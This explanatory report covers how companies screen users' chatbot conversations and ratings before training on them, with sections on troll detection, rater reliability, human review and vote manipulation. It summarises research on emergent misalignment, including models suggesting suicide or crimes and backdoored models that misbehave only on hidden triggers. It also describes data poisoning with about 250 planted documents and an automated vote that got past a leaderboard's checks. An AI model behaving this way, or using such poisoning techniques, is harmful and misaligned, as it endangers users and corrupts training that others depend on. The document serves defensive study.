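The simplest way to screen out harmful content is to drop it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) used only the non-toxic part of WildChat to train models that imitate users. But a company that drops every harmful request also loses its examples of how to refuse one. OpenAI removes such examples on purpose when it builds "helpful-only" models, internal versions meant to answer everything. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of one such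 model's post-training data, then rewarded the model for answering every query. The model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users.

Masking keeps a passage in the conversation but stops the model from learning to write it. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

$$L=-\sum_t m_t\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token $y_t$, given the tokens before it. If $m_t$ is 1 for the chatbot's words and 0 for the user's, the slur serves as context, but training doesn't directly make the model more likely to produce one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained their models this way in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. In the clinic conversation, masking the user's words would still train the model to imitate the chatbot's own insult.

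The third option is to keep the user's words as context and train on a safe reply, such as one that gives the correct closing time and explains how to get insulin that evening. The model then learns how to help an angry user, but someone has to write or check the reply.

A chatbot's original reply to a harmful message is often good enough to train on. In the LMSYS collection, OpenAI's classifier flagged a user's message in 831 conversations with Llama-2-13B-chat, but a reply from the model in only 53. Screening user messages and model replies separately would keep many useful refusals in the training data.

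Users' feedback can still teach a chatbot not to refuse harmful requests, because people often object when it rightly refuses them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on feedback inferred from 186,000 WildChat exchanges. They used an open language model, gpt-oss-120b, to look for unjustified complaints about refusals, and corrected about 572 labels. The smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4% of test cases with those corrections, compared with 28.5% without them. However, the corrections also reduced the share of harmless requests for which it preferred a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

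### What harmful examples do to a model

Training a model on bad examples in one subject can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on unrelated subjects, as *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts, while models trained on secure code did not.

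Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones.

The researchers then varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000 examples. Broad misbehaviour appeared at 25% with health advice and at 75% with code. At 5%, the model still passed the behavioural tests, but a pattern of internal activity that the team associated with a "toxic persona" had already strengthened.

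Other experiments found effects at lower shares of bad data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models became more dishonest when bad examples made up 1% of otherwise ordinary fine-tuning data, and also when they learned from simulated conversations in which 10% of users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that reducing the share of bad data made dishonesty less severe but did not eliminate it.

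Standard tests can miss the damage done by harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. In their highlighted example, with 20% poisonous recipes, the model seemed normal on the usual questions but misbehaved when the conversation involved fish or the sea. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned data can strengthen its effect. In one of its experiments, the poisoned examples paired cheating answers with a special instruction. Under an ordinary instruction, the trained models gave misaligned answers 3.2% to 5.9% of the time, whether none or all of their 970 training examples were poisoned, so testing with that instruction alone couldn't have revealed how much of the data was bad.

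These results don't establish what share of bad examples in the training data is safe. The experiments covered different topics and measured different things, from slight dishonesty to open malice. The same number of bad examples can also do more harm if they cover more topics, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), and users' conversations cover almost every topic.

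Whether a person or a language model wrote a harmful text may matter more than its subject. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written web pages about villains, domination and abuse. The models often became incoherent but rarely misaligned. Models trained on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages gave misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, and few incoherent ones. The team couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the language model's phrasing caused the difference. Chat transcripts contain both, so the chatbot's side of a conversation probably needs stricter screening than the user's.

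Researchers disagree about why the bad behaviour spreads. Wang and colleagues think models learn to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that bad examples bring out the malicious ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the behaviour spreads by similarity. The closer a question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the worse the answers became. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If they are right, a company that finds bad examples in its training data should start by testing the model on questions similar to those examples.

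The damage is partly reversible. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained above their original level.

### The case against heavy filtering

Removing all toxic text from the training data can leave a model poor at recognising toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total. The more of it a model was trained on, the better the model recognised toxic text.

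The models also wrote more toxic text, but this was easier to suppress. One way to suppress it is steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on a standard test, where lower is better:

| Treatment after pre-training | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
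| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

With steering, a 10% share of 4chan text in the training data worked best, and larger shares helped less. Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, especially the one trained on 4chan.

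Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argued in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter training data at all. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and on filtered versions of the same samples. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered version. Large models even benefited from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

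The filters in that experiment removed foreign-language, repetitive and low-quality pages, but none targeted abuse. The researchers also estimated that training on the whole archive without filtering would become the best choice only at about $10^{30}$ calculations, roughly 2,000 times as many as in the largest pre-training run they cite. They expect wrong information to remain harmful, because a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn it. A user who mistakes a holiday notice for the clinic's normal hours introduces the same kind of error.

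Both teams studied pre-training, but developers usually add users' conversations in post-training, when a model learns how to answer. The two papers therefore give good reason to include some toxic text in pre-training data, but only weak support for training a chatbot on toxic replies.

### Harm that isn't visible in the text

Whether an example is harmful can depend on the request that came with it. Researchers found that training a model on insecure code caused broad misbehaviour, but this largely stopped when the request said the code was for a security course. A filter that reads only the code would treat both cases alike.

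Bad advice can also look like good advice. Vetter and colleagues used harmful medical, legal and security answers whose creators had already removed everything that was overtly harmful or that safety classifiers had flagged as dangerous. Four models fine-tuned on 5,400 of the remaining answers still gave misaligned responses 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice in the same subjects. Catching such answers requires a person or another model to check whether they are true.

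*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) argues that sorting training examples into "harmful" and "harmless" discards useful information, because some examples do much more damage than others. The paper uses training data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if engineers added or removed particular examples. A company could use such estimates to decide which examples to check first.

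A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Cloud and colleagues, cited by Vetter and colleagues, showed that behavioural traits can transfer from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. A content filter has nothing to flag in such model-written text, however strict its threshold. Provenance can help, because a company that knows which model wrote a reply can exclude replies from models that later turn out to be faulty. But users also paste in text from other chatbots without saying where it came from, and some deliberately label bad answers as good.

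## Detecting trolls and coordinated manipulation

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for the Mill Road clinic and a user presses thumbs-up. The user might own a rival clinic, have clicked without reading, or have misread a notice. A content filter can't distinguish these cases, because the click is the same in all three. The company can learn more by looking at what else that user has rated.

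Filtering out users can work better than filtering out individual ratings. Suppose a company checks users' ratings against its own model's, which differ from an honest user's 20% of the time and from a troll's 70% of the time. If the company discards every rating that differs from the model's, it removes 70% of the trolls' ratings but loses 20% of the honest ones. Now suppose each user has given ten ratings, and the company discards all the ratings of anyone who differs from the model on five or more. If the differences are independent, it removes 95% of the trolls and only 3% of the honest users.

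### The SafetyMix benchmark

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which a classifier has to learn to distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones using labels from users who sometimes lie.

The messages came from a pool of 30,000 that crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, had produced for an earlier study. Half were ordinary. The other half were deliberately difficult, such as abuse that contains no swear words. Each experiment used 200 training messages, divided among simulated users with about ten messages each. Half of these users were helpers and half were trolls of one kind:

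| User | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helper | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | Correct |
| Standard troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Master troll | Difficult, safe and unsafe | 80% reversed |
| Lazy troll | Ordinary, safe and unsafe | 80% random |
| Safe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | All "safe" |
| Unsafe troll | Ordinary and difficult, safe and unsafe | All "unsafe" |
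| Gaslight troll | Difficult, all unsafe | All "safe" |

With standard trolls, about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers knew which ones, so they could measure how many each defence caught. They then tested the finished classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages.

### How the algorithms work

Most of the defences compare each user's label with a model's prediction, using a procedure called cross-validation:

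1. Split the training messages into several groups.
2. For each group, train a model on all the other groups.
3. Have that model predict the labels in the group it didn't train on.
4. Compare the predictions with the users' labels.

Holding a group back matters because a model trained on a false label may simply repeat it.

The simplest defence, removal by example, discards every message whose label differs from the model's prediction. Removal by user discards everything from a user whose share of such mismatches is too high. Removal by user and example first discards everything from the worst users, then discards the mismatched messages from everyone else. In each case, the researchers trained the final classifier on the remaining messages.

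They also tried a soft score, which weighs a message against its sender's record:

$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,g(\text{the user's other examples})$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label. If the user labels a message safe and the model assigns that label a 90% probability, $f$ is 0.9. $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets how much the message itself counts.

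Take $\alpha=0.5$ and two users who each submit a label with an $f$ of 0.9. The first user's other labels average 0.3, so the label's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. The second user's other labels average 0.9, so the label's score is 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 removes the first label and keeps the second, although the model rated them equally believable.

A good record gives less protection when the user is right and the model is wrong. If the second user submits a label with an $f$ of 0.2, the label scores 0.55 and the algorithm removes it. But such corrections are often a user's most useful contributions, since the model learns little from labels it already predicts.

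### Results on SafetyMix

This table gives the final classifier's error rate, averaged so that safe and unsafe messages count equally. Guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. "Perfect removal" means that the researchers already knew which of the trolls' data was bad and removed it.

| Defence | Helpers only | Standard troll | Master troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Lazy troll | Gaslight troll |
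|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 21% | 22% | 16% | 21% |
| Removal by example | 5% | 19% | 18% | 20% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Removal by user | 6% | 23% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 13% | 38% |
| Removal by user and example | 5% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 21% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Removal by user and example cut the error from 31% to 12% against standard trolls, close to the 8% achieved with perfect removal. It caught 83% of the troll examples, but only 54% of what it removed was troll data. When there were no trolls, it raised the error from 4% to 5%.

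Removal by user, which judges users alone, was less successful than removal by example, leaving an error of 23% against standard trolls. These trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, so removing them also discards good data, which makes the classifier less accurate when it has only 200 messages to learn from. The benchmark therefore supports judging each message together with its user's record, rather than banning everyone with a bad record.

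Every form of removal increased the error against gaslight trolls, who label unsafe text as safe. Removal by user and example produced an error of 28%, compared with 21% for no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contains no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. A model that has never learned to recognise veiled abuse will tend to label it safe, as the troll did. To fix this, a company would need some correct labels from a source other than its users, such as human reviewers.

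The experiments were small, and the model that checked the labels had only 128 million parameters. A modern language model would probably recognise more veiled abuse without users' labels, which should help most against gaslight trolls.

### BlenderBot 3

SafetyMix combined real messages with invented trolls. Meta had also put a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta planned to retrain the chatbot in batches on the data it collected.

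In *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers judged a sample of the conversations and rated 31% of the human messages as poor quality. They considered 42% of those, or about 13% of all human messages, rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were also more likely than others to send more, a pattern that user-based detection relies on.

Ju and colleagues tested the soft score on 527 of these messages. The senders had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers used the score from an existing safety classifier instead of the model's agreement with a label. Taking the sender's other messages into account identified poor messages more accurately than judging each one alone.

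People who are rude to a chatbot may still rate it honestly. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 BlenderBot 3 conversations and classed 26% of them as adversarial because a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. They then asked crowdworkers to judge the chatbot's replies:

| Chatbot's reply | Rated good, standard conversations | Rated good, adversarial conversations |
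|---|---:|---:|
| User gave no rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| User liked it | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| User called it off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |

Likes were less informative in adversarial conversations than in other conversations, but they were still useful, and complaints that a reply was off topic were about equally reliable in both. If a company discards all the ratings of users who swear, it will lose a lot of honest feedback.

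Xu and colleagues also measured how much user-based filtering improved a reward model. A reward model trained on 94,428 ratings from users matched crowdworkers' judgments 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions raised this to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels gave 88.8%, and combining them with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%. Filtering therefore closed only about a sixth of the gap between user ratings and crowdworker labels. The comparison favours crowdworkers, because they also labelled the test data, but it suggests that trolls were not the main reason users' ratings were less useful.

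A person's behaviour can also change. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbot conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online. Participants trolled the chatbot or were hostile in 21% of the conversations, though this rate is a poor guide to how ordinary users behave. Among conversations in which people responded, 29% contained hostility in the first wave of the experiment and 11% in the second, after the researchers had changed the chatbot's approach. A user's troll score should therefore fade with time, because otherwise one evening of trolling could exclude an honest user's data for years.

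### Several raters for each message

Cross-validation fails if trolls outnumber helpers and agree with one another, a weakness that SafetyMix didn't test. The checking models learn from the users' own labels, so they will learn the trolls' view and flag the helpers. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposed a solution from the automated marking of essays, where some human graders are stricter than others.

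Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis looks for patterns in who agrees with whom. It assumes that messages fall into two clusters and that each user has a fixed probability of labeling a message "safe" in each cluster. The analysis starts with a guess at these probabilities, works out which cluster each message probably belongs to, uses the result to improve the estimated probabilities for each user, and repeats. It needs very little computing power because it doesn't examine the text of the messages.

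Suppose two helpers and three trolls label an unsafe message. The helpers are right 95% of the time, and the trolls reverse the correct label 95% of the time. The helpers say "unsafe" and the trolls say "safe", so a majority vote gives the wrong answer, three to two. Latent class analysis has estimated each user's habits from other messages. If the message is unsafe, the probability of exactly these five answers is

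$$0.95^5\approx0.77$$

If the message is safe, all five users acted against their habits, which has a probability of about 0.0000003. The analysis therefore puts the message in the unsafe cluster. Once the company can tell trolls who always lie from helpers who always tell the truth, it can learn as much from either group.

Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five users labelling each message. The analysis remained highly accurate even when 90% of the users were trolls, provided they reversed 95% of their labels. It did badly when 90% were trolls who answered at random, sometimes worse than a majority vote. With only five helpers among the 50 users, a given message has about a 58% chance of having no helper among its five raters, and the analysis can extract almost nothing from random answers.

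The analysis produces two clusters but doesn't show which one is safe. Ilagan assumed it was the larger one. This is reasonable for a decent chatbot's replies, and probably for most users' messages too. In Xu and colleagues' adversarial conversations, crowdworkers judged 23% of the human messages inappropriate. But they judged 54.5% bad in some way, so the assumption would fail if raters were asked about quality instead of safety.

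Each user must also have used both labels at least once. Safe trolls and gaslight trolls never do, so the company would have to exclude them from the analysis, which might make this requirement a good defence against them. It would also exclude some honest users. If 10% of messages are unsafe, an accurate user who labels 20 messages has a 12% chance of never seeing an unsafe one.

The method needs five labels for every message instead of one. It also requires showing people's conversations to other users, which raises the privacy problems that redaction only partly solves. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare it directly with the SafetyMix defences.

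### Weighing raters by reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to preferences between two answers. The method estimates each annotator's reliability and the better answer in each pair at the same time. It treats some pairs as ties and drops them, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. In one of the paper's two datasets, 29% of pairs were ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting.

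The researchers applied this to three training methods, two models and two datasets, and it improved 32 of the 36 test scores. For example, one model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The annotators in these datasets were not chatbot users, so the gains came from handling mistakes and disagreement rather than catching trolls.

The lowest reliability scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few items, because the method couldn't estimate their reliability accurately. Many chatbot users will also have submitted very few items, so a company that blocked everyone with a low score would block a lot of newcomers it knew almost nothing about.

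Removing unreliable raters can also change the result. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was systematic, so it didn't cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. A filter for disagreement doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it can remove the ratings of people who honestly hold a minority view.

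### Detecting careless users

Getting five ratings of the same answer is rarely practical, since most users rate only replies in their own conversations. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes a way to estimate how carefully a user chooses without ratings from anyone else. The method uses the comparison mode in chatbots such as ChatGPT, which occasionally shows a user two answers and asks which is better.

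Normally both answers come from the same model. Cai and Li propose taking one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should usually prefer the stronger model's answer, while careless users will choose it about half the time. The probability that a user chooses it is

$$\frac12+\eta\left(\mu-\frac12\right)$$

where $\mu$ is how often a fully attentive user would choose it and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If $\mu$ is 0.9, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 90% of the time, a user with an $\eta$ of 0.5 picks it 70% of the time, and someone who clicks at random picks it 50% of the time. The company needs only each user's record of choices, not the conversations.

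Cai and Li tested filtering out inattentive users on 400 simulated users with 50 choices each. They compared training a model on all the choices with training it on only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the model's win rate against its untrained version from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another, with larger gains in two more. Keeping too few users made the model worse because it had too little data to learn from.

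Filtering also depends on the gap in quality between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without filtering, compared with 67% when the researchers used the simulated users' true attentiveness. But pairing a good answer with a very poor one can make users' choices less useful for training.

The method needs a fairly long record for each user. With only ten choices, a careless user has a 17% chance of picking the stronger model at least seven times by luck. The method also models only carelessness. A troll who always picked the worse answer would look inattentive, and the company would drop those ratings too. But a manipulator who answered honestly on every subject except one would look like an excellent rater.

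### How few examples an attacker needs

An attacker with a specific aim may need far fewer examples than ordinary trolls, who do damage by being numerous. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. The documents were meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

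About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. A hundred were too few. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data, success also depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the total. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect.

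A company therefore can't assume that its large supply of honest conversations will dilute a few hundred poisoned ones. It also can't judge a filter only by the percentage of bad data that remains. A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would reduce 250 to 25, but an attacker who submitted 2,500 would still get 250 through. These experiments used gibberish, which is easy to measure, and the largest models in use now are much bigger than the ones tested, so 250 is not a general threshold.

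Filters that examine one item at a time often miss poisoned examples when there are only a few. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones. Most of the filters caught none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 of 0.378.

Attackers can also use ratings to poison a model. *LLM Hypnosis* shows that a single ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone. But *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need many poisoned preferences to mislead a model trained on a fixed collection of them. These results needn't conflict, because the number required can depend on the attacker's goal and on how the company trains its model. The label-flip paper also proposes training methods that can withstand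 a limited number of reversed preferences, but a company using them has to estimate that number in advance.

Manipulators can influence a chatbot without using it, by posting comments on web pages that companies later collect for pre-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) recommends filtering comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and checking for text that has appeared since the crawler's last visit. All three depend on knowing where text came from and when it appeared. Stored knowledge needs its own controls, since a single planted entry may be enough to change an answer.

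### Fake accounts and rate limits

Every method that judges users assumes each account belongs to a different person. If one person controls 100 accounts, each account can have a short, unremarkable record.

Researchers have studied this problem on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and their votes determine a ranking of models. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates what manipulation would cost:

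$$\text{cost}=\left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{preparation}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of actions the manipulator needs, such as votes, and $m$ is the number the site allows per account. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. Suppose an account costs $2, a vote costs 1 cent, and the manipulator needs 1,000 votes. Leaving aside preparation, the manipulator pays $12 if one account can cast them all. If the site allows only ten votes per account, the manipulator needs 100 accounts and pays $210.

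Each defence raises one part of the cost of an attack. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an established email account makes new accounts more expensive, and barely inconveniences honest people who already have one. But it also removes anonymity, which may change what people ask. A rate limit lowers $m$. The paper suggests basing the limit on ordinary users' behaviour, for instance their median number of queries. That would restrict almost half of honest users, so a company that values its most active users might set it higher. Puzzles that are easy for people and hard for bots raise the cost of every vote.

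Bot checks don't always work, so sites also look for users who behave abnormally and discard their votes afterwards. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that researchers got an automated vote past Chatbot Arena's checks in October 2024, choosing a tie to avoid distorting the ranking.

One way to find manipulators is to calculate how probable a user's votes would be if they shared the usual preferences. In the Chatbot Arena work, researchers flagged users whose votes were so unusual that an honest voter would cast votes that extreme less than 1% of the time. This caught manipulators who voted at random when the model they wanted to promote or demote wasn't involved, but it missed those who voted to match the public ranking. The researchers then tried publishing slightly altered rankings so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger alterations caught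 more manipulators but made the ranking less accurate.

The 1% threshold would also flag about 10,000 of every million honest voters. The researchers concede that no defence could stop a wealthy manipulator who hired enough real people. Their defences make manipulation more expensive, which may be enough to deter a manipulator who has little to gain.

### Agreement among people who usually disagree

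Another defence is to give more weight to agreement between people who seldom agree. The social network X does this in Community Notes, where volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes. Its algorithm predicts each rating from the rater's general leniency, the note's quality, and how closely the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. If only one political camp likes a note, the algorithm attributes the support to viewpoint and raises its estimate of the note's quality only slightly. X publishes a note only if its estimated quality passes a threshold.

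This makes it harder, but not impossible, to win by sheer numbers. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues calculated in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of below-median notes over the threshold. The calculation covered only the core algorithm, without existing safeguards such as detection of groups that rate together, so the real system was probably harder to manipulate than the figure suggests. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since added defences against this kind of manipulation.

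Contributors to Community Notes choose which notes to rate, so a group can concentrate on one. In Ilagan's method, the company assigns messages to raters at random. If a manipulator controls five of 50 accounts and five accounts rate each message, the manipulator has about a 0.5% chance of holding a majority on any particular message. Random assignment makes it much harder to target a message, though it doesn't help with ratings that users give in their own chats.

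### Limiting one user's influence

A company can also limit how much any one user can change the model, without deciding who is a troll. One way is to use the median of users' ratings instead of the average. Suppose five people rate an answer 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The average and the median are both 0.7. If the first person exaggerates by changing 0.5 to 0, the average falls to 0.6 but the median stays the same.

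*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a median rule of this kind and proves that it limits what a labeller can gain by lying. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), however, presents a model in which people can still have a reason to misreport under a median rule, and the median can remain less accurate than the best single labeller no matter how long the system runs. A median protects against a few extreme ratings partly because it gives no extra weight to better-informed people.

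The company can also cap the number of examples it takes from each user, as it would for user-level differential privacy. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* used the same number of examples per user at each training step for simplicity, and suggested that varying the number might preserve more of the model's quality. A company could allow more from users with a long and reliable record, though that would also reward manipulators who behave well for months.

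Limits like these weaken when one person has many accounts. Under differential privacy, the $\varepsilon$ values of those accounts add up, just as they do for one user's separate records.

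## Human reviewers

All the automatic checks described so far depend on human judgment. Content filters learn from examples that people have labelled, and the SafetyMix defences failed against gaslight trolls partly because no trustworthy person had labelled the veiled abuse. Companies therefore pay reviewers to read some conversations.

Reviewers label examples for filters and decide cases where a filter's score is close to the threshold. They also audit samples of what the filter let through, since it doesn't record what it misses, and rate the chatbot's answers. In the BlenderBot 3 research, a reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels was more accurate than one trained on four times as many user ratings.

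Reviewers can also check users' claims against sources outside the conversation. If a user writes that a clinic closes at four on Fridays, a reviewer can phone the clinic. A language model with web access could do some of this work, and companies already use models for much of the routine judging. But someone still has to test the model's judgments against a separate standard, as Zeng and colleagues did by relabelling a sample themselves.

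### A review procedure

A company with a filter that scores messages from 0 to 1 might organise the work like this (the cut-offs are invented):

1. Keep messages that score below 0.2 and drop those above 0.9. Send everything in between to reviewers, along with a sample from each of the other two groups.
2. Redact personal data before anyone reads the messages.
3. Have two reviewers label each message separately, following the same written guidelines.
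4. Ask a third reviewer to decide when the first two disagree.
5. Pass threats to someone's life, and other emergencies, to trained specialists at once.
6. Measure how often reviewers agree, and rewrite the guidelines where they often don't.

Reviewers' guidelines need worked examples of borderline cases as well as definitions. If the rule is just "flag harassment", reviewers will disagree about whether to flag a user who calls the chatbot useless. Worked examples settle many such questions in advance, including whether to flag abuse that a user has pasted in for translation.

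Using several reviewers reduces mistakes. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Calling in the third reviewer only to break ties gives the same result with less reading, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. The first two would disagree on 18% of messages, so each message would need 2.18 readings on average instead of 3. In practice the gain in accuracy is smaller, since a message that misleads one reviewer is likely to mislead another.

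### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of messages on which two reviewers agree can be misleading, because they would agree on many by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Ada and Ben each label the same 100 messages:

| | Ben: harmful | Ben: harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ada: harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Ada: harmless | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 90 messages, so their observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.90. Each calls 20% of messages harmful. If they had picked those messages at random, both would say "harmful" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "harmless" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for a chance agreement $p_e$ of 0.68. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

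$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx0.69$$

Now suppose harmful messages are rarer. Ada and Ben each flag six of the 100, but only one message is flagged by both. They still agree on 90 messages, yet kappa is only 0.11, because almost all of those 90 are harmless messages that neither had reason to flag.

A low kappa can mean that the guidelines are vague, that a reviewer is careless, or that reasonable people disagree about the messages. Labels may be wrong even when kappa is high, because two reviewers who misread a rule in the same way will agree with each other. To catch such errors, a company can mix in messages whose correct labels specialists have already settled.

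### What a random sample can find

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 items, chosen at random from everything the filters let through, and find nothing wrong. If the true share of bad items is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below 0.1%. When reviewers find no bad items, dividing 3 by the number inspected gives roughly this upper limit.

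For ordinary abuse, this is a useful result. For poisoning it is much less reassuring, because 0.1% of a million documents is 1,000, and 250 were enough to poison every model that Souly and colleagues tested. If an attacker has planted 250 documents among $N$, the chance that $n$ random checks include at least one is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{N}\right)^{n}$$

| Documents in total | Random checks | Chance of drawing a planted one |
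|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 3,000 | 53% |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 95% |
| 10 million | 3,000 | 7% |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 95% |

Reviewers must also recognise planted documents, which may look like ordinary remarks about opening hours. If they recognise only half of those they read, the 53% falls to 31%. Finding one leaves 249 in the data, but the company can then search for clues such as similar wording or other messages from the same account.

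Reviewers therefore need targeted samples. Suppose automatic checks flag 10,000 of the million documents as suspicious, including 150 of the 250 planted ones. Checking 100 flagged documents at random would give a 78% chance of finding a planted one, which is higher than the chance from 3,000 random checks across the whole collection. Reading all 10,000 and removing every planted document found would still leave 100 in the data. That was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it might be enough elsewhere.

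Reviewers can use earlier safeguards to choose what to read, such as near-identical messages from different accounts, submissions from users whose ratings are unusual, and items that two filters classify differently. But if they read only these, they see only what the company already suspects. They still need a smaller random sample to estimate the overall rate of bad data and to find problems that nobody anticipated.

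### Project Lily

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, sometimes including whole conversations, and to rate and criticise the chatbot's replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The report was based on leaked internal documents and real prompts.

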